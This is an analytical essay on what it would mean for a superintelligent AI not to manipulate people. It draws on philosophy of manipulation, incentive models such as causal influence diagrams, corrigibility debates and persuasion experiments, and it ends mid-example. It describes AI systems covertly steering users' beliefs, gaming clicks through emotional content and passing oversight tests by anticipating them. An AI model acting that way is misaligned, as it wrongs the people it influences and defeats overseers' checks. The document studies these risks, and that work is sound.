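# What it would mean for a superintelligence to leave humans unmanipulated

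## Why a far stronger mind cannot avoid influencing people

Manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs, values or choices that is wrong because of how it is done, regardless of any harm it causes. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including predicting and persuading people. Many people who work on AI safety want such a system, if anyone builds it, not to manipulate the people it deals with, but it is hard to say what that would involve. Ignorance helps a person avoid manipulating a friend, since nobody knows which remark at breakfast will tip the friend's decision that afternoon. A superintelligence might know which remark would do so, and it might also know what effect staying silent would have.

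The phrase "wrongful in its manner" doesn't specify what makes manipulation wrong, which people disagree about. It also allows for manipulation that is justified. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On a common view, the interrogator does right on balance, but it would be better still to get the answer without manipulation. Some philosophers prefer a neutral definition, one that doesn't imply manipulation is wrong. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, defines the term first and then asks when manipulation is wrong. The disagreement over definitions matters less than it seems to, because anyone who adopts a neutral one must still work out which cases of manipulation are wrong, and why.

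### Manipulation and its neighbours

Rational persuasion means influencing people by offering reasons and evidence they can weigh. A mechanic who shows a driver the worn brake pad and explains the risk of waiting is persuading rationally. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative tactics in language models, similarly contrasts persuasion, which can work through reasons a person consciously evaluates, with manipulation, which often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits weaknesses in people's judgment.

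Coercion works by force or the threat of it, as when a thief demands your money or your life. Sunstein points out that it is usually blunt and open, and typically depends on the victim understanding the threat. Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, which a deceiver can do without saying anything false. Sunstein's example is a seller who advertises a flight at "just $199" and does not mention the fees that bring the price to $299. His example of manipulation is a father who wants his adult child to visit him in a remote part of California. The father says that he raised the child for all those years, that it wasn't always fun, and that no one knows how long he has left. He makes no threats and everything he says may be true, but he is using guilt to get the child to visit.

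Philosophers have tried to say what such cases have in common, and most of their accounts fall into three families.

The oldest intuition is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising, if it worked the way people imagine, would be the pure case, because a hidden message would make you buy a drink without using your judgement. Taken literally, this definition excludes almost all manipulation, since even someone being guilt-tripped can still deliberate. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The counterexample in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a teenager nagging for a new phone. The parent knows exactly what is going on and why, yet most people would still call nagging manipulative. Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence is too broad, because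 it would include dressing up for a job interview.

On the trickery account, manipulating people means getting them to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. This account fits Iago, who makes Othello suspicious without good reason, but it explains peer pressure poorly. Adolescents who want a friend to smoke can truthfully tell him that they will think less of him if he refuses. They have given him no false belief, and it is hard to name any other faulty mental state they have caused.

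The pressure account easily covers the smokers. It places manipulation partway between rational persuasion and coercion, as a push that the target could resist, but only by accepting some unwelcome consequence. Faden, Beauchamp and King, writing on informed consent in medicine, describe a physician who makes clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient, unconvinced, takes it to keep on good terms. The account leaves out misdirection. Iago doesn't pressure Othello when he leaves the handkerchief where it will mislead him. Most defenders of the pressure account accept this, and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

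Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers more cases than either alone, but doesn't explain why both count as manipulation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. This problem is larger for a superintelligence than the usual counterexamples suggest. An AI that gave up lies and threats could still choose among thousands of true and relevant things to tell someone, each of which would influence that person differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even plain nutrition labels might steer shoppers towards health and away from taste just by what they list.

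### A person who wants different things at different times

Three technical terms help state the difficulty. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in every situation it may face. A reward function scores outcomes and can model what a person wants at a given time. A counterfactual is what would have happened if one thing had been different.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that can, at each step, either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his original state. In his original state, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to believe them. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he wants the system always to show them, even if he later stops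 believing them. Bob therefore has two reward functions, and no policy scores best on both.

Suppose the system's designers tell it to maximise the score Bob would give at each moment. The first exposure scores −100, because the original Bob hates it. Every later exposure scores +100, because the converted Bob now does the scoring. Over more than two steps, the best policy is to convert him and keep him converted. This is an incentive for influence, a feature of an AI's objective that rewards changing a person.

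Even leaving Bob alone can change his beliefs. If he already believes the theories, he will lose those beliefs when the system does nothing, and he would object to that. The arithmetic also doesn't determine which Bob to listen to. Carroll and colleagues observe that the same mathematical structure can make the influence look welcome if the story is different. If the conspiracy theories are replaced with a sport that Bob dreads now but would come to love, many readers will switch to favoring the influence.

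### Petrov's breakfast

In *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) isolates the role of foresight. On 26 September 1983, early-warning satellites reported five nuclear missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who saw the report, disobeyed orders by not passing it on, which may have prevented a nuclear war. Armstrong asks whether Petrov decided freely, then varies the story.

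Scenario one is the historical incident. In scenario two, the incident is still going on and Petrov has not yet decided. The two scenarios differ only in date, so if he is free while deciding, his decision was still free once he has made it, and learning the outcome does not make him any less free. In scenario three, the incident is over but we do not know what he chose. This differs from scenario one only in what we know, and Petrov's freedom can hardly depend on what somebody else knows.

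In scenario four, we also learn that Petrov would have decided the other way if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge (Armstrong invented the menu). Armstrong grants that this scenario is less comfortable. It is easier to accept that a decision had causes than to be told that the cause was porridge. Still, the scenario adds only a piece of information to the story.

In scenario five, somebody deliberately gave Petrov the porridge to determine his decision, which Armstrong calls manipulation. In scenario six, a man with a gun forces Petrov not to report, which is coercion. Petrov can still choose in the philosopher's sense, since he can report and die, so the problem must lie at least partly outside his head.

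Most of the difficulty is in explaining why it should matter whether Petrov's porridge affected his decision by chance or because someone served it for that purpose. Petrov, his porridge and his decision are the same in both cases, and as Armstrong says, someone had to settle what Petrov ate that morning anyway.

Armstrong then replaces the cook with a butler AI. He thinks we have to accept that an AI will often know in advance what we will decide, that it will know how to influence the decision, and that in many circumstances it will have to do so. The butler must give Petrov eggs or porridge or let him go hungry, and hunger has consequences too. Armstrong proposes a form of indifference, in which the AI knows how its actions affect our decisions but does not choose them for that effect.

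Readers objected to the post from two sides. One objection was that knowledge is less innocent than the early scenarios suggest. If you hand a child what looks like a water pistol, knowing that it fires something lethal, you are responsible for the deaths even though the child freely pulled the trigger, and the better you can predict such outcomes, the closer your negligence comes to murder. This seems right, and it fits what Armstrong says about Petrov. Knowing more about what someone will do makes you more responsible for setting up the situation, without making their choice any less free. A butler that knows what serving the eggs will lead to is therefore responsible for more than serving breakfast.

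The other complaint was that a good AI ought to serve the porridge, given the alternative. Armstrong agreed that saving the world is a clearly positive case. He still wanted an account of non-manipulation, partly because some people value non-manipulation for itself and partly because corrigibility requires it. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let people correct, redirect or shut it down, without steering them away from wanting to.

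### The argument from foreseen influence

The reasoning behind the butler generalises to any AI that predicts people well.

1. Whatever the AI does in dealing with a person, silence and refusal included, the person ends up with somewhat different beliefs, values or choices than another available act would have produced.
2. The AI foresees these differences.
3. An agent that picks one act from several, foreseeing what each will do to a person, picks what happens to that person.
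4. So whenever the AI deals with a person, it picks how that person changes.
5. Picking how another person changes is manipulation.
6. So the AI manipulates everyone it deals with.

Hardly anyone will accept the conclusion. It would class the AI's most careful honest answer with its worst lie, and the word "manipulation" would no longer distinguish one kind of influence from another. We therefore have to reject some premise, and the proposed criteria for telling manipulation from other influence differ in which one they would have us reject.

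Premise 1 is hard to deny, but it only compares acts with one another and doesn't set a baseline. Criteria that compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise do set one, usually the AI doing nothing (the "inaction policy"), and count only departures from it. Limits on what the AI may say or reach also bear on premise 1, because they make the differences between acts smaller. Limits on what it may know bear on premise 2, though Armstrong thinks it would be foolish to constrain an AI that way. Criteria that look at the AI's aims, or that require it to be indifferent to its effect on people, reject premise 3, because under them foreseeing a change does not amount to choosing it.

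Under the remaining criteria, the argument holds through line 4, but premise 5 is false. The AI does choose how people change, but the change is unobjectionable if, depending on the criterion, the AI works in the open, or the person consents, would endorse the result on reflection, keeps values that are still their own, or is not at the AI's mercy.

### The cafeteria

Economists and lawyers had a version of this dispute long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) imagine the director of a company cafeteria where the order of the food affects what people take. She can arrange the food to make customers better off, to make them as obese as possible, or at random, but she has to put it in some order. Their real-world example is the American workplace pension. When employees had to sign up, 49 percent joined at first, compared with 86 percent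 when the employer enrolled them unless they opted out. Thaler and Sunstein note that no law of nature sets the contribution of an employee who returns no form at zero. Requiring everyone to choose is not neutral either, because it produces an enrolment rate between the other two and forces a choice on people who would rather not make one.

Such arrangements are called choice architecture, and a nudge is one that steers people but leaves them free to choose otherwise. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, finds choice architecture everywhere. Shops display some products first, for example, and television viewers favour low-numbered channels even when switching takes almost no effort. He concludes that choice architecture is unavoidable.

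The standard reply is that although some influence is inevitable, this doesn't justify shaping people's choices intentionally. Pedersen (2022), who defends nudging in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, summarizes the critics' argument that intentional shaping is avoidable and imposes one person's will on others. Hausman and Welch, quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, even find such shaping more intrusive in one respect than open coercion. They think a driver who buckles up to avoid a fine has at least made a choice, but they would not say the same of someone who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message.

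The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to show why unavoidable influence does not excuse manipulation. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into one another. He takes advantage of the crowding to shove a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Somebody was bound to bump into the rival, but that does not excuse Jones for shoving him out.

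Jones, however, could have stood still and left the jostling to the crowd. In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, Ivanković and Moles (2025) ask whether the reply still holds when no such alternative exists. Their Carolyn manages a school cafeteria and can predict fairly well what customers will take under every layout, including the one she gets by changing nothing. When a customer complains that she is steering him, she answers that she had to put the food somewhere and knew what people would choose wherever she put it. Naïve Bill, a week into his training, can predict the effect of only one layout. If he uses it, the customer has a fair complaint, because Bill could have picked a layout whose effects he did not know. Later Carolyn loses her job, and untrained staff arrive by chance at nearly the same arrangement. James, as expert as she was,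 then takes over and happily leaves it unchanged. Ivanković and Moles see no moral difference between Carolyn choosing the arrangement and James keeping it.

They claim this only for some cases, because human experts seldom know enough. Carolyn can predict how a crowd of customers will shift, but not what the customer who complains will eat. A superintelligence that had talked with him for a year might be able to predict that, and then those cases would include most of its dealings with him. It would also have far more ways to influence him. Carolyn has a handful of layouts and a lunch hour, whereas an AI in a long conversation repeatedly chooses from an enormous number of sentences, so it could turn him into a much wider range of people.

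Ivanković and Moles's case is weaker on intention. They suggest that foreseeing effects comes close to intending them when the effects are reasonably certain, and they cite experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people judged a foreseen harm much as if the agent had meant it. As they acknowledge, the same pattern did not appear for foreseen benefits. The evidence therefore only partly supports premise 3, and it concerns people's judgments, which could be mistaken.

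They conclude that when prediction is reliable, we should stop arguing about the form of influence and argue about its content, meaning the direction in which it pushes people. But manipulation was supposed to be a fault of form. If their conclusion carries over to an AI that always predicts reliably, the charge of manipulation might be only a complaint about where people end up.

The subway example suggests that some complaints are still justified when affecting someone is unavoidable. Suppose Jones could foresee which passenger would end up on the platform for each way he could stand. He would knowingly put somebody off the train whatever he did, and it would be unfair to blame him for that alone. But if he had a whole carriage to choose from and picked the man competing for his job, that man would still have a grievance.

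## Judging influence by its aims and its openness

The man on the platform would probably complain that Jones chose him in order to get the job. He might also complain that Jones gave him no warning, so he couldn't brace himself. Many definitions of manipulation are based on complaints like these about the influencer's aim and concealment. Such definitions appeal to people writing rules for an AI because it seems possible to check what a system is trying to do, and whether it is open about it, without first deciding which changes in people are good.

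### Four factors and how to test for them

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts earlier definitions of manipulation by four factors: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It also discusses how one might test an AI for each.

Incentives for influence, like the one to convert Bob, can arise without anyone intending them. If a video service trains its recommender to maximise watch time, the recommender has an incentive to start users on a ten-part series, because people who have spent hours on something feel they have to finish it. Researchers look for such incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's decisions to the things they affect, and from there to its reward. If a path from decision to reward passes through the user's beliefs or moods, the system has an incentive to control them. It is often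 unclear how to draw the diagram for a real system, and a system with an incentive may never act on it. This test would also flag many useful systems. For example, a program that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises is rewarded for changing what the pupil believes about maths, and it is useful only if it does so.

Intent is meant to separate systems that reliably pursue an incentive from systems that influence people by accident. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Hal Ashton, whose definitions they cite, borrows from criminal law. On his basic definition, an AI intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A superintelligence dealing with someone it can predict would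 nearly always meet the first three conditions, so whether it intended a result would depend only on whether it benefits. Oddly, an AI whose objective is the user's welfare would then intend every improvement in the user, because each one benefits it in the relevant sense.

Another approach starts from Kenton and colleagues' rough definition of an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. One could apply this to Armstrong's butler. Suppose that eggs now led Petrov to keep quiet about the missiles and porridge no longer did. If the butler switches to eggs, it was choosing breakfast to influence his decision. If it keeps serving porridge because Petrov likes porridge, it wasn't. This test requires only observing behaviour, so it could work on a system whose internal workings nobody understands. But a superintelligence that recognised the test could pass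 by serving porridge anyway.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of the specific ways an AI is trying to change them. Asking them is an unreliable test, because people, including a system's designers, are often wrong about how the system works, and asking someone whether a system changed them encourages them to answer yes. Researchers could instead measure how well people understand the system, for instance by having them predict what it will do.

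One test for harm is whether the person would have been better off had the AI not acted. Applying it requires judging what would have happened otherwise and which changes are bad, and for political beliefs the second judgment is itself a political dispute. Carroll and colleagues therefore leave harm out of their definition. They say an AI manipulates people when it behaves "as if" it were acting on an incentive to change them, on purpose and covertly.

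The words "as if" cover systems that have no incentives. Suppose an untrained recommender happens to have random starting values that make it covertly influence users, in many settings, to keep watching. It has no objective but behaves as though it had one, so Carroll and colleagues count it as manipulative. They say the same of a lookup table, a list of stored responses, that covertly influences everyone who uses it. If the table influences one person in one setting and acts randomly everywhere else, they think it probably isn't manipulative.

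They need this distinction because any behaviour is optimal for some objective. You can always invent one that awards a point only for that exact behaviour. They suggest counting only objectives that describe the behaviour much more briefly than a full list of it would. "Keep people watching" is a brief description of the table that influences everyone. For the other table, the objective would have to specify the one person and the one setting, so it would be about as long as the behaviour it described.

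The brevity of a description helps to distinguish a pattern from an accident, but it helps less in distinguishing a good aim from a bad one. Suppose an AI advises a woman for a year, and she leaves her job and moves to another city. "Help her find out what she wants" and "make her depend on its advice" are both short descriptions, and both might fit every message the AI sent. An investigator could look for situations where the two aims would lead to different advice, but an AI that foresaw the investigation could avoid those situations.

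### Whether a manipulator needs a mind like ours

In *Manipulative Machines* (2022), the philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson ask whether a superintelligence without humanlike mental states could manipulate anyone. Most accounts of manipulation describe a manipulator who intends something. By those accounts, a machine without intentions would never manipulate the people who talk to it, but that would not make them any safer. Someone whom such a machine had talked into giving away her savings would have much the same complaint as the victim of a human swindler.

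The "as if" in Carroll and colleagues' definition partly avoids the problem, because it requires only that behaviour fit an aim. They admit that this may not be enough for an AI whose concepts differ from ours. Such an AI might act on some part of a person's mental state that we have no concept for, and its planning might not look like planning to influence a mind, even when it has that effect.

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), Tarsney drops intent and covertness from the definition. He argues that standards for AI shouldn't have to wait until we know whether these systems have intentions, which philosophers dispute and nobody can easily check. He instead judges a statement by whether it leads people away from what they would endorse under better conditions. Dropping intent also means dropping much of covertness, because covert influencers usually hide an intention.

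This is a sensible way to deal with machines whose minds are hard to understand, but it leaves out the machine's aim, which matters. In *The limits of corrigibility*, which Armstrong wrote before his essay about Petrov, an ageing billionaire asks his valet to teach him what makes a good charity. The valet could push him towards almost any criterion because the billionaire's own ideas are so vague. One reader of the essay suggested that everything depends on the valet's motive. It is fine for an AI in the valet's position to steer him towards charities with low administrative costs because it has noticed that he is frugal, but not because such charities are easier for the AI to evaluate. The conversation and the donation might be the same in both cases, but the motives predict different behaviour later, for example when the billionaire takes an interest in a cause that is hard to evaluate.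 Even someone who cares only about outcomes therefore has a reason to want to know the AI's aim.

### Hidden influence and its counterexamples

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. Hiding the influence matters because people can't consent to influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it when they would want to. Carroll and colleagues agree that manipulation has to be covert. They think that someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they go along with it, and coerced if they refuse but are influenced anyway.

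Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), argues that manipulation need not be hidden, based on overt cases like that of a teenager who nags a parent into giving in. Few people would call the parent a victim of coercion. Hidden influence can also be harmless. A teacher who starts a nervous pupil on an easy exercise may do better not to mention why.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, believe or feel something, and doesn't care whether the chosen method shows that person any reasons for it. This is another test of aims, but it concerns why the influencer chose the method. Ordinary manipulators are usually easy to spot, since guilt and flattery reveal few reasons. A superintelligence's method might be a true and relevant sentence that is also the most effective one available. We would have to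 ask whether the AI chose the sentence because it reveals reasons or because it works, and whether the AI would still have said it if it revealed reasons just as well but was unlikely to work.

Covertness is also harder to use as a test when one party is much more capable than the other. Carroll and colleagues apply the term to the specific ways an AI is trying to change someone. An AI that compares ten thousand wordings of a paragraph, and knows how each would affect the reader, probably couldn't explain its choice in terms the reader could follow. If openness requires the reader to understand that choice, everything such an AI writes to produce an effect is covert. Requiring the AI to be open only about its goal is more realistic but protects the reader much less.

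### Asking the AI what it is trying to achieve

Armstrong doubted that anyone could define corrigibility by listing forbidden methods, such as trickery, threats and emotional abuse. An AI could probably learn to avoid these, but that would achieve nothing if it could convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that it doesn't matter whether the conversation is pleasant. If asked whether he wanted his AI to try to make him value something without his knowledge, he would say no. So he proposed asking the AI, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it says it is trying to get him to believe X, he can say he doesn't want that, and a corrigible AI will stop. If it gives a false or unrepresentative answer, he can ask related questions and look for inconsistencies. To avoid being caught,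 the AI would have to invent an elaborate set of lies that fit together.

Christiano liked this approach because it leaves no unclear cases. The AI is either behaving corrigibly or putting sophisticated effort into undermining the user's understanding, and these are very different situations. The test might define corrigibility even if nobody carried it out in most conversations. Jones would also fail the test, because he could hardly tell the man beside him what he was trying to achieve.

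Armstrong thought this was better than other versions of corrigibility he had seen, but that it relied too heavily on the AI succeeding in informing the user. An AI that wants to mislead can easily do so with truthful answers. If asked what it is trying to achieve, the valet could truthfully say that it is helping the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specifies.

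Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, raised an objection that applies even if the AI has no wish to mislead. Suppose the AI tells Christiano that, according to its best understanding of moral philosophy, he probably ought to value X, though he currently doesn't. It offers to go through the most important arguments for and against. The AI is entirely honest, but its understanding of moral philosophy is biased: it gives too much weight to some kinds of argument and too little to others. It also works hard to make the arguments easy to understand, which has the side effect of making them very convincing. Christiano can ask as many questions as he likes, get honest answers to all of them, and still end up convinced that he should value the wrong thing. Dai noted that the same could happen with beliefs about facts, or with plans.

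Christiano accepted that this could happen, but said that people who think through moral questions on their own also get them wrong. His goal was an AI that tries to help us the way we want to be helped, without a guarantee against moral error. Dai answered that he wasn't asking for a guarantee, but wanted an AI at least as competent in philosophy as in science and persuasion. Otherwise, he thought, small errors in how it handled people's values could compound, particularly since many users have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change. Christiano agreed that this was a real problem but gave it a lower priority than corrigibility.

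Dai's example isn't manipulation in the ordinary sense, since we don't usually call a sincere friend manipulative for having poor judgment. But a friend with poor judgment usually has limited powers of persuasion, and we can check that friend's judgment against other friends'. A superintelligence could be far more persuasive than it is wise, and it might make the same biased case to millions of people. A criterion based on aims and openness would not count this as manipulation, even as those people's values moved in a direction nobody had chosen.

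### Two developers' written rules

Anthropic put some of this into practice in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026. The rule against manipulation is mainly about technique. Claude should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency, and should appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also asks Claude to apply a version of the disclosure test to itself. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

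OpenAI puts more weight on whose purpose the influence serves. The December 2025 version of its Model Spec forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. OpenAI's examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising viewpoints. Anthropic also covers selective framing, but treats it as a matter of honesty because it can create a false impression.

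The two rules could lead to different judgments of the same act. An AI with no agenda might frighten a man into seeing a doctor by exaggerating his risk of cancer. That would clearly break Anthropic's rule about emotional appeals, but OpenAI would have to object on other grounds, such as honesty. Both companies would have trouble with Dai's example, because that AI has no agenda, exploits no weakness and would willingly disclose everything it was doing. A rule about technique is also open to Armstrong's objection that a capable enough AI can get the same results by agreeable means.

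### What experiments have found

Experiments on current models offer some evidence about whether technique matters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an initial view on a question of public policy, investment or health, then either discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards with one-sided information. The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. In some, the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or a false sense of urgency. In others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

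In the conversations about public policy, at least one of the techniques appeared in 30.3 percent of the model's responses when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8 percent when it was not. But the instructions did not significantly affect how often the model changed people's policy views or got them to sign a petition. The results on other topics were less uniform. With the instructions, the model more often strengthened people's existing views about investments and more often reversed their preferences about health supplements.

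Akbulut and colleagues also found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other people and casting doubt on one's surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting it. Still, frequent use of manipulative techniques isn't a reliable sign of greater influence, so banning them might leave most of a model's influence intact.

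The model hid its goal in both kinds of conversation, so we can't determine from that study what hiding contributes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this more directly in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. Its instructions were to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Some participants saw no notice, others saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third group saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions. The chatbot was identical for all three groups and had no information about what a participant had seen.

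Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people given no notice, and by 13.1 points among those shown the AI label. The similarity is unsurprising because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. Support rose by only 6.3 points among people who had seen the instructions, and they also rated the conversation about 0.6 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale.

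That last result is a problem for the view that manipulation must be covert. On that view, the people who had read the instructions faced less manipulation than anyone else in the study, yet they reported the most. One explanation is that they were judging an attempt at concealment, which the researchers had exposed by showing them the instruction to conceal. In that case, people who notice less manipulation may just know less about it. The card revealed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so it is unclear which of these led people to report more manipulation.

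Openness does not always weaken an argument. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories, included a version where the researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them. Their belief in the theories still fell by 9.1 points, which was not detectably less than in the standard version. The AI's effect depended on evidence, and was much smaller when the AI was told to persuade without facts or reasoned counterarguments.

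Disclosure can make people reject good information, so whether influence survives disclosure doesn't reliably separate rational persuasion from manipulation. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message that described the model as biased against their political party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 percent, even though the model was correcting a mistake. More general warnings can also reduce persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 people in all, of a warning that people can prompt language models to persuade, and so to give biased or selective information.

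The largest apparent difference between covert and open persuasion comes from a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

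This does not show that hiding an aim makes persuasion weaker. The covert chatbot had to wait for users to bring up the policy, while the open one had a whole conversation about it, so they differed in exposure as well as secrecy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept the conversation the same and varied only what people knew, and the chatbot was about twice as effective when its aim was hidden. The field experiment does suggest that a chatbot has trouble changing political views in passing. But a low success rate wouldn't excuse the covert chatbot. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, a system that plans covert influence on people who turn out not to be susceptible has still attempted manipulation.

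Openness also looks like weak protection given how persuasive current models are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours, moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points. AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

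The advantage seems to come from how much information AI supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing inaccuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false.

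Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found something similar among 3,996 Americans. Models with permission to lie could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, and people the AI was misleading rated it as more informative than people it was correcting did. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting the theories. If people can't tell when an AI is misleading them, asking them is a poor test for covertness, as Carroll and colleagues feared.

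There are reasons to interpret these numbers cautiously. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the effects measured in studies haven't appeared in everyday life, where people can ignore a chatbot or change the subject.

The experiments suggest that covertness has a limited role as a criterion for judging influence. Telling people a persuader's aim can reduce its influence on them, but telling them only that it is an AI does little. Even an AI that is open about its aim can change many people's minds, and the size of its effect doesn't show whether it wronged them. Secrecy may be good evidence that an attempt to influence people is wrong without being the reason it is wrong.

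We can't infer much about a superintelligence from these experiments. The models argued for positions that researchers had assigned, usually in one short conversation, and the results are averages over many people. No study tested an AI that could predict how one particular person would respond to each thing it might say. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also wrote their disclosure themselves and kept the chatbot from adapting to it. A superintelligence that had to disclose its own aims would know how each wording would affect the reader. It could tell a suspicious man bluntly that it hoped to change his mind because it had foreseen that bluntness would win him over.

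## Knowing the effect on people without choosing for it

An AI can foresee that bluntness will win a man over and still be blunt for a different reason, such as that he asked a short question and wants a short answer. Armstrong's criterion, indifference, lets an AI foresee such an effect but not act in order to produce it.

Keeping an AI ignorant of its effects on people doesn't remove its incentive to influence them. A recommender with no concept of a political opinion can still learn by trial and error that people who see certain articles click more often the following month. It will then keep changing their opinions without knowing it, and it couldn't warn anyone who asked what a month of those articles would do to them. Indifference changes what the AI is rewarded for without limiting what it knows.

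### Finding the incentive

Designers have to find an incentive for influence before they can remove it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) shows exactly when a causal influence diagram allows such an incentive. In its example, a system chooses which posts to show a user and is rewarded for the user's clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. The system could use the indirect effect to get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, since it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on.

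Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. To check whether an AI has one over some variable X, let the AI act in the way that earns it most, but give X the value it would have had under a different decision, d. The incentive exists if the expected reward changes:

E[U with X as under d] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the AI's reward and E is the expected value. Everitt and colleagues proved that tracing the arrows finds exactly the variables over which such an incentive is possible. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is, because that depends on the numbers.

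A hypothetical news app will show a reader called Ana one article about a local tax this morning. Its reward is the number of times she clicks this week. She has a 60 percent chance of clicking on a balanced report and a 50 percent chance of clicking on an angry one. Later in the week, the app will offer her ten more articles about the tax. She will click on four of them if she is still a moderate, and on eight if she has become a furious opponent of the tax. The balanced report leaves her moderate. The angry article has an even chance of making her a furious opponent, so it leads to six later clicks on average.

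The balanced report therefore yields 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 expected clicks, and the angry article yields 0.5 + 6 = 6.5. The app shows her the angry article even though she is less likely to click on it. If her opinions turned out as they would have after the balanced report, showing her the angry article would yield only 4.5 expected clicks. The app thus has a control incentive over her opinions, worth two clicks.

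Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding such a system instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The model has to predict what the original Ana would click on, not what she would click on after a week of angry articles. Designers might achieve this by training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post alone. The app would still try to find articles she likes, but changing her preferences would no longer increase its reward.

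### Cutting the route through a person's opinions

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalise this method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage through deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example, since few people would trust a software company to write down which ones its users should have. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt would rather remove any incentive to influence those beliefs.

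Under their path-specific objective, the designers choose a default action, and the AI estimates how the delicate part of the world would turn out under that action. It then scores every other action as though the delicate part had turned out that way, while letting the action's other effects follow as usual. If Z stands for Ana's opinions, the ordinary score of an action is the expected reward given the action and the Z it causes. The path-specific score instead uses the Z that the default would have caused.

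Suppose the default is to show Ana nothing this morning, which would leave her moderate.

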